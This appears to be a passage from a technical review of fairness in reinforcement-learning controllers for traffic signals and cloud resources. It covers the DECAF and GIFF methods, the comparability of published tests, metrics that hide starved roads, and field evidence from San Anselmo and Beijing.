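A fairness term can also help agents learn. FAirLight, which limits long green lights, had slightly shorter travel times than the same learner without limits. A limit only removes options, so if it caused the improvement, the unrestricted learner had missed a better policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* found that a fairness penalty for its robot vehicles did not reduce overall efficiency, and suggests that the penalty may have helped them find policies that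 work across varied traffic patterns. But the robots also had a new routing system that sent them to intersections short of robot vehicles, so the routing may explain the result instead.

Dividing resources fairly at each moment can improve long-run efficiency. *Achieving Efficiency via Fairness in Online Resource Allocation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for allocating resources as demand arrives, without knowing future demand. The method divides resources in a weighted alpha-fair way in each time slot, and over a long period it does as well as the best plan made with full knowledge of demand. In network switches, it prioritizes short data flows and avoids starvation without knowing flow sizes in advance.

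### DECAF and the whole trade-off curve

Raising the weight on fairness in steps from zero shows how much output the system loses for each gain in equality. The zero-weight case also serves as the control, which is trained only to maximize total output.

DECAF was designed for this. In its "split" version, which has separate networks for utility and fairness, the central allocator gives each possible action the score

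Q = (1 − β)U + βF

where U is the utility that the action should bring the agent and F is the expected improvement in fairness. Both networks learn from the same experience, but each from its own reward. The weight β enters only when the allocator combines the two estimates, which is why an operator can change it after training.

Suppose the allocator can choose between an efficient allocation with U = 10 and F = 2, and a fairer one with U = 8 and F = 5. It chooses the efficient one when β is below 0.4 and the fairer one when β is above 0.4. Kumar and Yeoh prove that raising β never makes the chosen allocation less fair, provided the estimates are perfect and look only one step ahead. For longer horizons, they rely on experiments.

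However, a weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises. If a third allocation has U = 9 and F = 3, it is fairer than the first and more efficient than the second, but no value of β selects it. At β = 0.4, it scores 6.6, while the other two score 6.8. An operator who wanted at least 9 units of output and as much fairness as possible would need a constraint on output instead of a weight.

DECAF has two other versions. The "joint" version learns the weighted sum with one network, so it must be retrained for each β. The "fair-only" version trains only the fairness network and takes the utility estimates from an existing system.

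Kumar and Yeoh tested all three on five small games, none of which involved traffic signals or real cloud workloads. The table shows the split version in four of these games, at the β that maximized 0.1 times total utility minus 0.9 times the variance.

| Game | β | Total utility | Worst-off agent | Equal share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, one job, no grid | 0.2 | 95.8 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
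| Four agents, one job on a grid | 0.2 | 88.6 | 18.1 | 22.2 |
| Five agents making parts | 0.8 | 99.4 | 16.0 | 19.9 |
| Ten pac-men | 0.5 | 108.1 | 8.9 | 10.8 |

The fifth game has a built-in conflict between output and equality. At each step, five agents compete for one resource, which is worth 0.2 if the first agent gets it, 0.4 if the second does, and so on up to 1 for the fifth. Always serving the fifth agent earns 1 per step, while equal turns earn an average of 0.6, which is 40% less. The same selection rule gave a β of 0.999 here, compared with 0.2 in the job games, so an operator can't reuse one system's β in another and expect the same balance.

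In all five games, output was lower and equality higher at β = 1 than at β = 0. In the pac-man game, FEN's agents collected more than selfish agents and shared more equally, but with a central allocator that already aimed for the highest total, more equality meant less output. For example, the joint version with β = 0.2 collected 140 but gave its worst-off agent 3.6, whereas the split version in the table collected 108 and gave its worst-off agent 8.9. The rules differed slightly from those of Jiang and Lu's game, since the allocator assigned targets that agents could not change on the way. Even so, the contrast suggests that FEN's higher total came from overcoming selfish behaviour.

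In the pac-man game, Kumar and Yeoh reproduced nearly the whole curve with only three trained split models by varying β after training. The fair-only version could do this too, but it sometimes gave worse trade-offs, and in the job game on a grid it totalled only 62. They think a large β leads agents into situations that the existing utility estimates do not cover well.

### GIFF and fairness without retraining

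The General Incentives-based Framework for Fairness, or GIFF, needs no fairness network at all. It uses an agent's existing Q-value as a forecast of how much an action will add to that agent's utility. From this it calculates the fairness gain ΔF, which is how much the chosen fairness measure would change if only that agent's total rose by the forecast amount. The allocator then uses the score

(1 − β)Q + β(ΔF + δC)

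where C is a correction for what other agents could have done with the same resource, and δ is its weight. To obtain C, GIFF subtracts the average fairness gain from giving the resource to the other agents that could use it. It then multiplies the difference by the gap between this action's Q-value and the agent's lowest one.

The correction matters when an agent must give something up before another can take it. Suppose two agents have totals of 9 and 1, fairness is measured by the sum of logarithms, and holding a job for another step is worth 1. The richer agent's fairness gain is log(10/9), or 0.105, from keeping the job and zero from leaving it. Without the correction, the richer agent would never leave, even with β = 1. The poorer agent would gain log 2, or 0.693, from the same step, so the richer agent's correction is 0.105 − 0.693 = −0.588. Once δ exceeds about 0.18, the score for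 keeping the job is negative and the richer agent leaves.

Kumar and Yeoh tested whether fairness reduces efficiency in a game in which four agents share a job for 100 steps, and nobody earns anything in a step when the job changes hands. One agent that never leaves earns 100. Simple turn-taking earns 50 in total because half the steps are changeovers. The best equal plan lets each agent work for 24 steps, for a total of 96. Equality reduces the total by 4% or 50%, depending on how the agents take turns. With alpha-fairness and δ of about 0.1, GIFF came close to the best plan without the length of the game as an input. With the generalised Gini function, high values of both β and δ led back to simple turn-taking, so more weight on fairness lost half the possible output without making the shares more equal.

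A larger test simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan, using real requests from between 8 a.m. and noon. Fairness meant low variance between neighbourhoods in the share of requests served, or between drivers in the number of trips. GIFF achieved better trade-offs than SI, an earlier method designed for ridesharing. For passengers, a variant of SI that ignored negative fairness incentives did as well as the matching variant of GIFF. For drivers, however, raising the SI variant's fairness weight too far made the number of trips less equal than with no fairness adjustment.

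Kumar and Yeoh also used GIFF to assign households to one of four kinds of help, based on each household's predicted probability of becoming homeless again. They repeated the test for 38 household features, such as race and family size, and measured fairness by the Gini coefficient between the groups that each feature defined. For 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce the coefficient by 60%. They defined the price of fairness here as the total probability of renewed homelessness with the adjustment divided by the total without it. A price of 1 therefore means no loss and 1.05 means a 5% increase, whereas no loss is 0 on the scale used by Bertsimas and colleagues.

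GIFF's theory guarantees that the agents' separate fairness gains never add up to more than the real improvement, for alpha-fairness, the generalised Gini function, the minimum utility and the negative of the variance. The sum can be far below the real improvement. If two agents both have totals of 5 and both gain 1, the outcome remains perfectly equal, but each gain considered alone appears to raise the variance from 0 to 0.25. The guarantee assumes that forecasts are accurate and that no agent's total ever falls. A traffic signal with rewards based on waiting violates the second assumption, since every extra second of waiting lowers someone's total.

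## How far the results can be compared and applied outside simulation

Designers of fair controllers usually choose their own simulation, baselines and measure of fairness. The table lists twelve of the main tests, eight on road traffic and four on computing platforms. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Reinforcement Learning and Simulation* (2026), a thesis from the University of Ghardaia in Algeria included in the table, trains a PPO controller on delay, queues, throughput and Jain's index across directions of travel.

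| Test | Users compared | Measure reported | Agents | Simulator or data | Runs | Strongest rivals | Fairness in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and colleagues, signals | Intersections | Total and longest wait, coefficient of variation | 9 | SUMO, artificial grid | – | Fixed cycle, WQMIX | Generalised Gini function |
| Raeis and Leon-Garcia | Vehicles | Longest and 95th-percentile wait | 1 | SUMO, one intersection | – | Max-pressure | Squared waits |
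| Haydari and colleagues | Directions | Time with a green over the limit | 1 and 16 | CityFlow, Hangzhou | Last 100 episodes | Same learner without limits | Limit on green time |
| Satheesh and Powell | Phases and lights | Share over the limits | 12, 16 and 48 | CityFlow, real traffic data | – | Agents with fixed penalties | The same limits |
| Zhang and colleagues, Elgin Street | People | Average delay | One network for 3 signals | Simulated Melbourne street | 20 per scenario | Other learned controllers | None |
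| Poudel and colleagues | Vehicles and pedestrians | Total and longest wait | 1 | Simulated campus street | 10 | Same agent, milder penalty | Longest wait times queue |
| *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* | Approaches | Longest starvation | Robot vehicles at 18 intersections | Simulated Colorado Springs | – | Earlier learned controller | Variance of queues |
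| *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Reinforcement Learning and Simulation* | Directions | Jain's index | – | SUMO | – | PPO without fairness | Jain's index |
| Zimmer and colleagues, data centre | Hosts | Bandwidth, coefficient of variation | 16 | Iroko | – | Fixed equal shares | Welfare function |
| Cheng and colleagues | Service teams | Agreement between ranks | 2 policies | Simulator fitted to Microsoft data | 10 | Greedy policy, single agents | The same ranks |
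| Yao and colleagues | Servers | Completion times | 2 and 6 | Physical machines, Wikipedia traffic | – | Five hand-written rules | Evenness of remaining work |
| Zhang, Wang and Wang | Customers | Jain's index | 1 | Alibaba records | – | Four earlier schedulers | Undefined "fairness loss" |

A dash means that no figure is listed.

Hardly any of these results can be compared directly. The coefficient of variation appears twice, both times in work by the same team. Jain's index also appears twice, once for directions of travel and once for a quantity that the paper does not define. The longest vehicle wait is the only measure that two separate teams report, but Poudel and colleagues give theirs as a percentage reduction.

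In four of the twelve tests, the designers judged fairness by the same quantity they had trained for. Haydari and colleagues and Satheesh and Powell used limits, Cheng and colleagues used ranks, and the thesis used Jain's index. Five other tests used a different measure from the one in training. Of the remaining three, Poudel and colleagues included the longest wait as one factor in the reward, the Elgin Street controller had no fairness term, and the last paper's loss is undefined.

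A good score on the measure used in training shows that training worked, but users may still be badly served. In the thesis, the version with the most weight on fairness had a Jain's index of 0.83 on a route it had not trained on, above the 0.8 that the thesis treats as acceptable. Jain and his co-authors proved a bound which implies that, at an index of 0.83, the best-served direction gets at least 2.4 times as much as the worst-served. The thesis also concludes that this version generalises well, because it let 600 vehicles through on the new route, compared with 459 in training. But demand was lopsided on the training route and symmetric on the new one, so the new route may have been easier. In training, the version trained for efficiency let 655 vehicles through.

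The score that Cheng and colleagues use is also hard to carry over to another platform, because it grows with the number of teams and they do not report how many teams there were.

### Rivals, networks and random seeds

A controller's reported gain depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a PPO controller cut average delay by 46.3% compared with fixed-time signals, but by 34.4% compared with actuated signals, which adjust green times based on detector readings. *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) found little difference in delay between learned and commercial adaptive controllers at a simple junction, although the learned ones kept queues shorter at a more complex one.

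Results also depend on how well the baseline is tuned. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with optimised actuated signals and found that it still reduced delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement. This range is more informative about fairness than an overall average because it indicates that no movement was made worse off to benefit the others.

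A method can also perform worse than another because it receives less information. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, tested GNN-MPC, a controller with no fairness objective that uses a learned traffic model to plan signal phases a short time ahead. On a simulated network of 21 intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, its average travel time was 76.7 seconds shorter than under max-pressure. But GNN-MPC also received counts of cars queuing further back from the signal. When the researchers gave max-pressure the same counts, its travel time fell by 41.3 seconds, more than half the gap.

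The choice of road network can hide differences between designs. In the same study, replacing the learned traffic model with a conventional one added only 3.3 seconds to travel time on a regular grid but 72.6 seconds in Ingolstadt. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites a survey in which 62% of studies of learned signals used synthetic road networks and traffic. Only one of the survey's 160 papers took account of pedestrians.

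Random variation is a bigger problem for fairness than for efficiency, because the longest wait varies much more between runs than the average does. *MTLight* (2024) ran each of its baselines with three random seeds and reported the mean. Three runs would be far too few for the longest delays in *FairSCOSCA*. The average longest delay differed by 369 seconds between max-pressure and the imitation of existing systems, but with three runs of each, that difference would have a standard error of about 379 seconds. With twenty runs of each, the standard error would be about 147 seconds, which would make chance an unlikely explanation.

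Repeated evaluation measures how well a given controller performs in different traffic, but not how often training produces a bad controller, which a city would want to know before training its own. Cheng and colleagues used ten seeds to evaluate each policy. Nguyen and colleagues ran 25 evaluations on each network but trained each learned controller only once for the comparison.

Averaging over episodes can hide a very bad one. In the grid tests of GNN-MPC, a comparison method that used independent DQN agents had average travel times of 149 to 156 seconds in three scenarios with road incidents, 220 seconds in a fourth, and 573 seconds in a fifth, where an incident closed a road completely. The overall average of 250 seconds matches none of the five scenarios and is less than half the average for the road closure.

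### Cars that never arrive

Many studies calculate travel time from finished trips alone. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control* (2022) defines average travel time and average delay this way, and *DynSTGAT* (2021) leaves out every vehicle still on the road when the simulation stops. The SUMO simulator's default settings encourage this practice by recording a trip only when the vehicle arrives (*TripInfo* page). A fair comparison has to include the missing vehicles and the time cars spend waiting to enter the network, according to SUMO's documentation, which lists the settings that do this.

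The omission can make a controller that never serves one road look perfectly fair. Suppose that in one hour 1,000 cars use a main road and 40 use a side road, one every 90 seconds. One controller never gives the side road a green light, and every main-road car waits 5 seconds. A second controller serves both roads, and each car waits 10 seconds on the main road or 40 seconds on the side road.

| | Starving controller, finished trips | Starving controller, all cars | Controller that serves both roads |
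|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 5 s | 76 s | 11 s |
| Longest wait | 5 s | 3,600 s | 40 s |
| Jain's index of waits | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.79 |

The starving controller performs better on all three measures if only finished trips count, but worse on all three if the 40 stranded cars are included with their waiting times up to the end of the hour. Even then, the figures understate the delay, because those cars have not yet finished waiting.

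*A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model* (2025) reports the share of vehicles that arrive as well as their travel time, which helps. But 96% of vehicles would arrive under the starving controller, and the missing 4% could be mistaken for ordinary congestion unless the researchers broke the figure down by road.

In Ingolstadt, max-pressure left 193 of 4,240 scheduled vehicles outside the network in an average run because their entry roads had no room, while GNN-MPC left 12. Averaging travel time over only the admitted vehicles would favour a controller that keeps vehicles out, so Nguyen and colleagues measure travel time from each vehicle's scheduled departure and include those that never enter.

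SUMO can also mask starvation. If a vehicle stands at the front of a queue for more than 300 seconds, SUMO by default treats this as gridlock and moves the vehicle to the next free road on its route. A side road that never got a green would therefore still lose about one car every five minutes. Researchers can switch this feature off, but they cannot exempt vehicles waiting at red lights, according to a 2025 reply by Mirko on SUMO's mailing list. An earlier thread on the list, *Teleporting Vehicle*, offers a rule of thumb that large simulations can tolerate such transfers if they affect less than 0.1% of traffic. In a run with 4,240 vehicles, that allows four transfers, all of which could come from the same side road.

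### Evidence from the field

In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning signal controller in use on real streets. Several cities have since given AI control of traffic signals, but public accounts of the systems in San Anselmo and Beijing do not describe them as using reinforcement learning.

San Anselmo, California, installed an AI-assisted traffic signal system at its busiest intersection in August 2025. According to the US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), the system simulates traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted signal plans. Time spent in traffic there fell by about 30%. The summary does not give separate figures for each road that meets at the intersection.

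Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes an AI traffic-signal system at 19 intersections in Beijing's Haidian district. At 13 of them, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. Beijing Daily's *"AI交警"上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) covers a second system, which has controlled up to 62 intersections in the Chaoyang district since June 2026. It reports that average delay at the main intersections fell by more than 15%, and by 30% at best, while drivers on the main road stopped 25.2% less often. It gives no figure for the worst intersection or for the side streets. Side streets matter most here because a green wave on a main road can lengthen the red light for everyone who crosses it.

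At ten intersections in another large Chinese city, a language model trained with reinforcement learning proposes signal timings, and traffic officials approve them before use. The model's timings alternated weekly with manual control for six weeks. In the evening rush hour, the average queue was 9.3% shorter with the model's timings than under manual control, and the maximum queue was 4.4% shorter, so the worst case improved by less than half as much as the average. Queue length also does not measure how long anyone waited.

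There is even less field evidence for clouds. Cheng and colleagues did not publish shares or approval rates by team from Microsoft's live quota system. Yao and colleagues ran their test on physical machines, which removes much of the doubt about simulation, but the test had no customers to compare.

None of these accounts gives the distribution of waits or shares. The operators of some signals probably already have the data, because the San Anselmo system tracks every car, bicycle, bus and pedestrian around the intersection, and the Haidian system reconstructs the paths of individual vehicles.

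### Why a street differs from a simulator

In a simulator, an agent can get the exact number of waiting cars and how long they have waited, but real detectors cannot provide such exact data. Chen and colleagues explain that wire loops in the road are accurate but wear out, that cameras and radar work less well in bad weather, and that cameras also work less well at night. In the survey they cite, 67% of papers named no source for the data their agents would need.

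Sensor faults can make a controller less fair while barely changing average delay. If the detector on a quiet side road fails, a controller trained with a penalty on squared waiting times registers no car there, so the penalty doesn't grow as the driver waits. Average delay hardly changes because so few cars use the road. A maximum red time would still limit the driver's wait, since it doesn't depend on a detector. Overcounting is less harmful. The engineers behind Surtrac, an adaptive system already in use, considered it acceptable because it only gives the queue some spare time.

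Even a working detector covers only part of the road. In Ingolstadt, many lanes at the signals are short, and queues extend back beyond the measured stretch. A controller that minimises measured queues may then hold cars beyond that stretch, where the detectors don't count them. It could still score well on fairness between approaches if the designers calculated the score from the same detectors.

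Cooperation depends on messages, which real networks lose or delay when the connection is weak. Decentralised SOTO counts missing estimates as zero, so a broken link during training would remove an intersection's traffic from its neighbours' fairness calculations.

Cities' safety rules also prescribe minimum greens, clearance times and pedestrian phases, while many studies use simplified signal timing. A pedestrian phase that takes 20 seconds from every cycle leaves less green time to share, so the balance an agent learned without that phase may no longer hold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* avoids part of this difficulty by training on the full eight-phase layout that field controllers use, but notes that researchers have not tested learned signals enough under changing demand.

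Drivers themselves cause some of that change. *MTLight*, for example, fixes the number of vehicles and where each trip starts and ends. On a real street, shorter waits on a side road would attract drivers from the main road, perhaps within days if their phones suggest the route. The side road's regular users would then lose some of the time they had saved, and its residents would get more traffic. Replayed cloud records have the same weakness, because the recorded requests stay the same even if the scheduler would reward customers for inflating them.

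### Whether simulation is enough

A simulator can repeat the same traffic under different controllers, which is impossible on a real street. Nguyen and colleagues gave every controller the same vehicles, incidents and random seeds and compared the results in pairs, which removes much of the random variation that would obscure differences in a field trial. A simulator can also record every wait, including those of cars that never get through, and can test a road closure without trapping real drivers. If its errors affect all controllers alike, it may still rank them correctly even when the simulated times are wrong.

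Controllers may well rank differently on real roads than in simulation, since their ranking can reverse even between two simulated networks. CoSLight, one of the learned controllers in the GNN-MPC study, had an average travel time 32% shorter than fixed-time signals on the grid and 43% longer in Ingolstadt. Claims about fairness are especially uncertain because they concern the few people who wait longest, whose waits often come from broken detectors, closed roads and unusual demand that simulations tend to leave out.

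Simulation is enough to reject a design, since a controller that starves a side road under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better with faulty sensors. It can also support a narrow claim, such as that squaring the waiting times shortened the longest wait on a particular network. Showing that a city's drivers or a cloud's customers are treated fairly requires records of what happened to them.

A convincing trial of signals would alternate the learned controller with well-tuned actuated control, by day or by week, at the same intersections. Engineers would record the delay of every vehicle and pedestrian from the moment they join a queue, however far back, including those who turn round or are still waiting when a period ends. They would report the median delay, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the longest wait for each approach and each hour. They would also need to log detector faults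 and manual overrides, count traffic on neighbouring streets to detect drivers changing route, and follow a sample of vehicles through several signals to measure delay over whole trips. At least one fairness measure should be one that the agents did not train on, chosen before the trial starts.

Such a trial need not be very long. A side road with 40 cars an hour produces about 5,000 waits in a week of 18-hour days. Six weeks split evenly between two controllers would give each about 15,000 waits, so the longest 0.1% would still include about 15 waits.

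On a cloud platform, the equivalent record would list what each customer requested, received and used, and how long each job waited. It would have to include jobs that customers cancelled or that never ran, which correspond to cars that never arrive.
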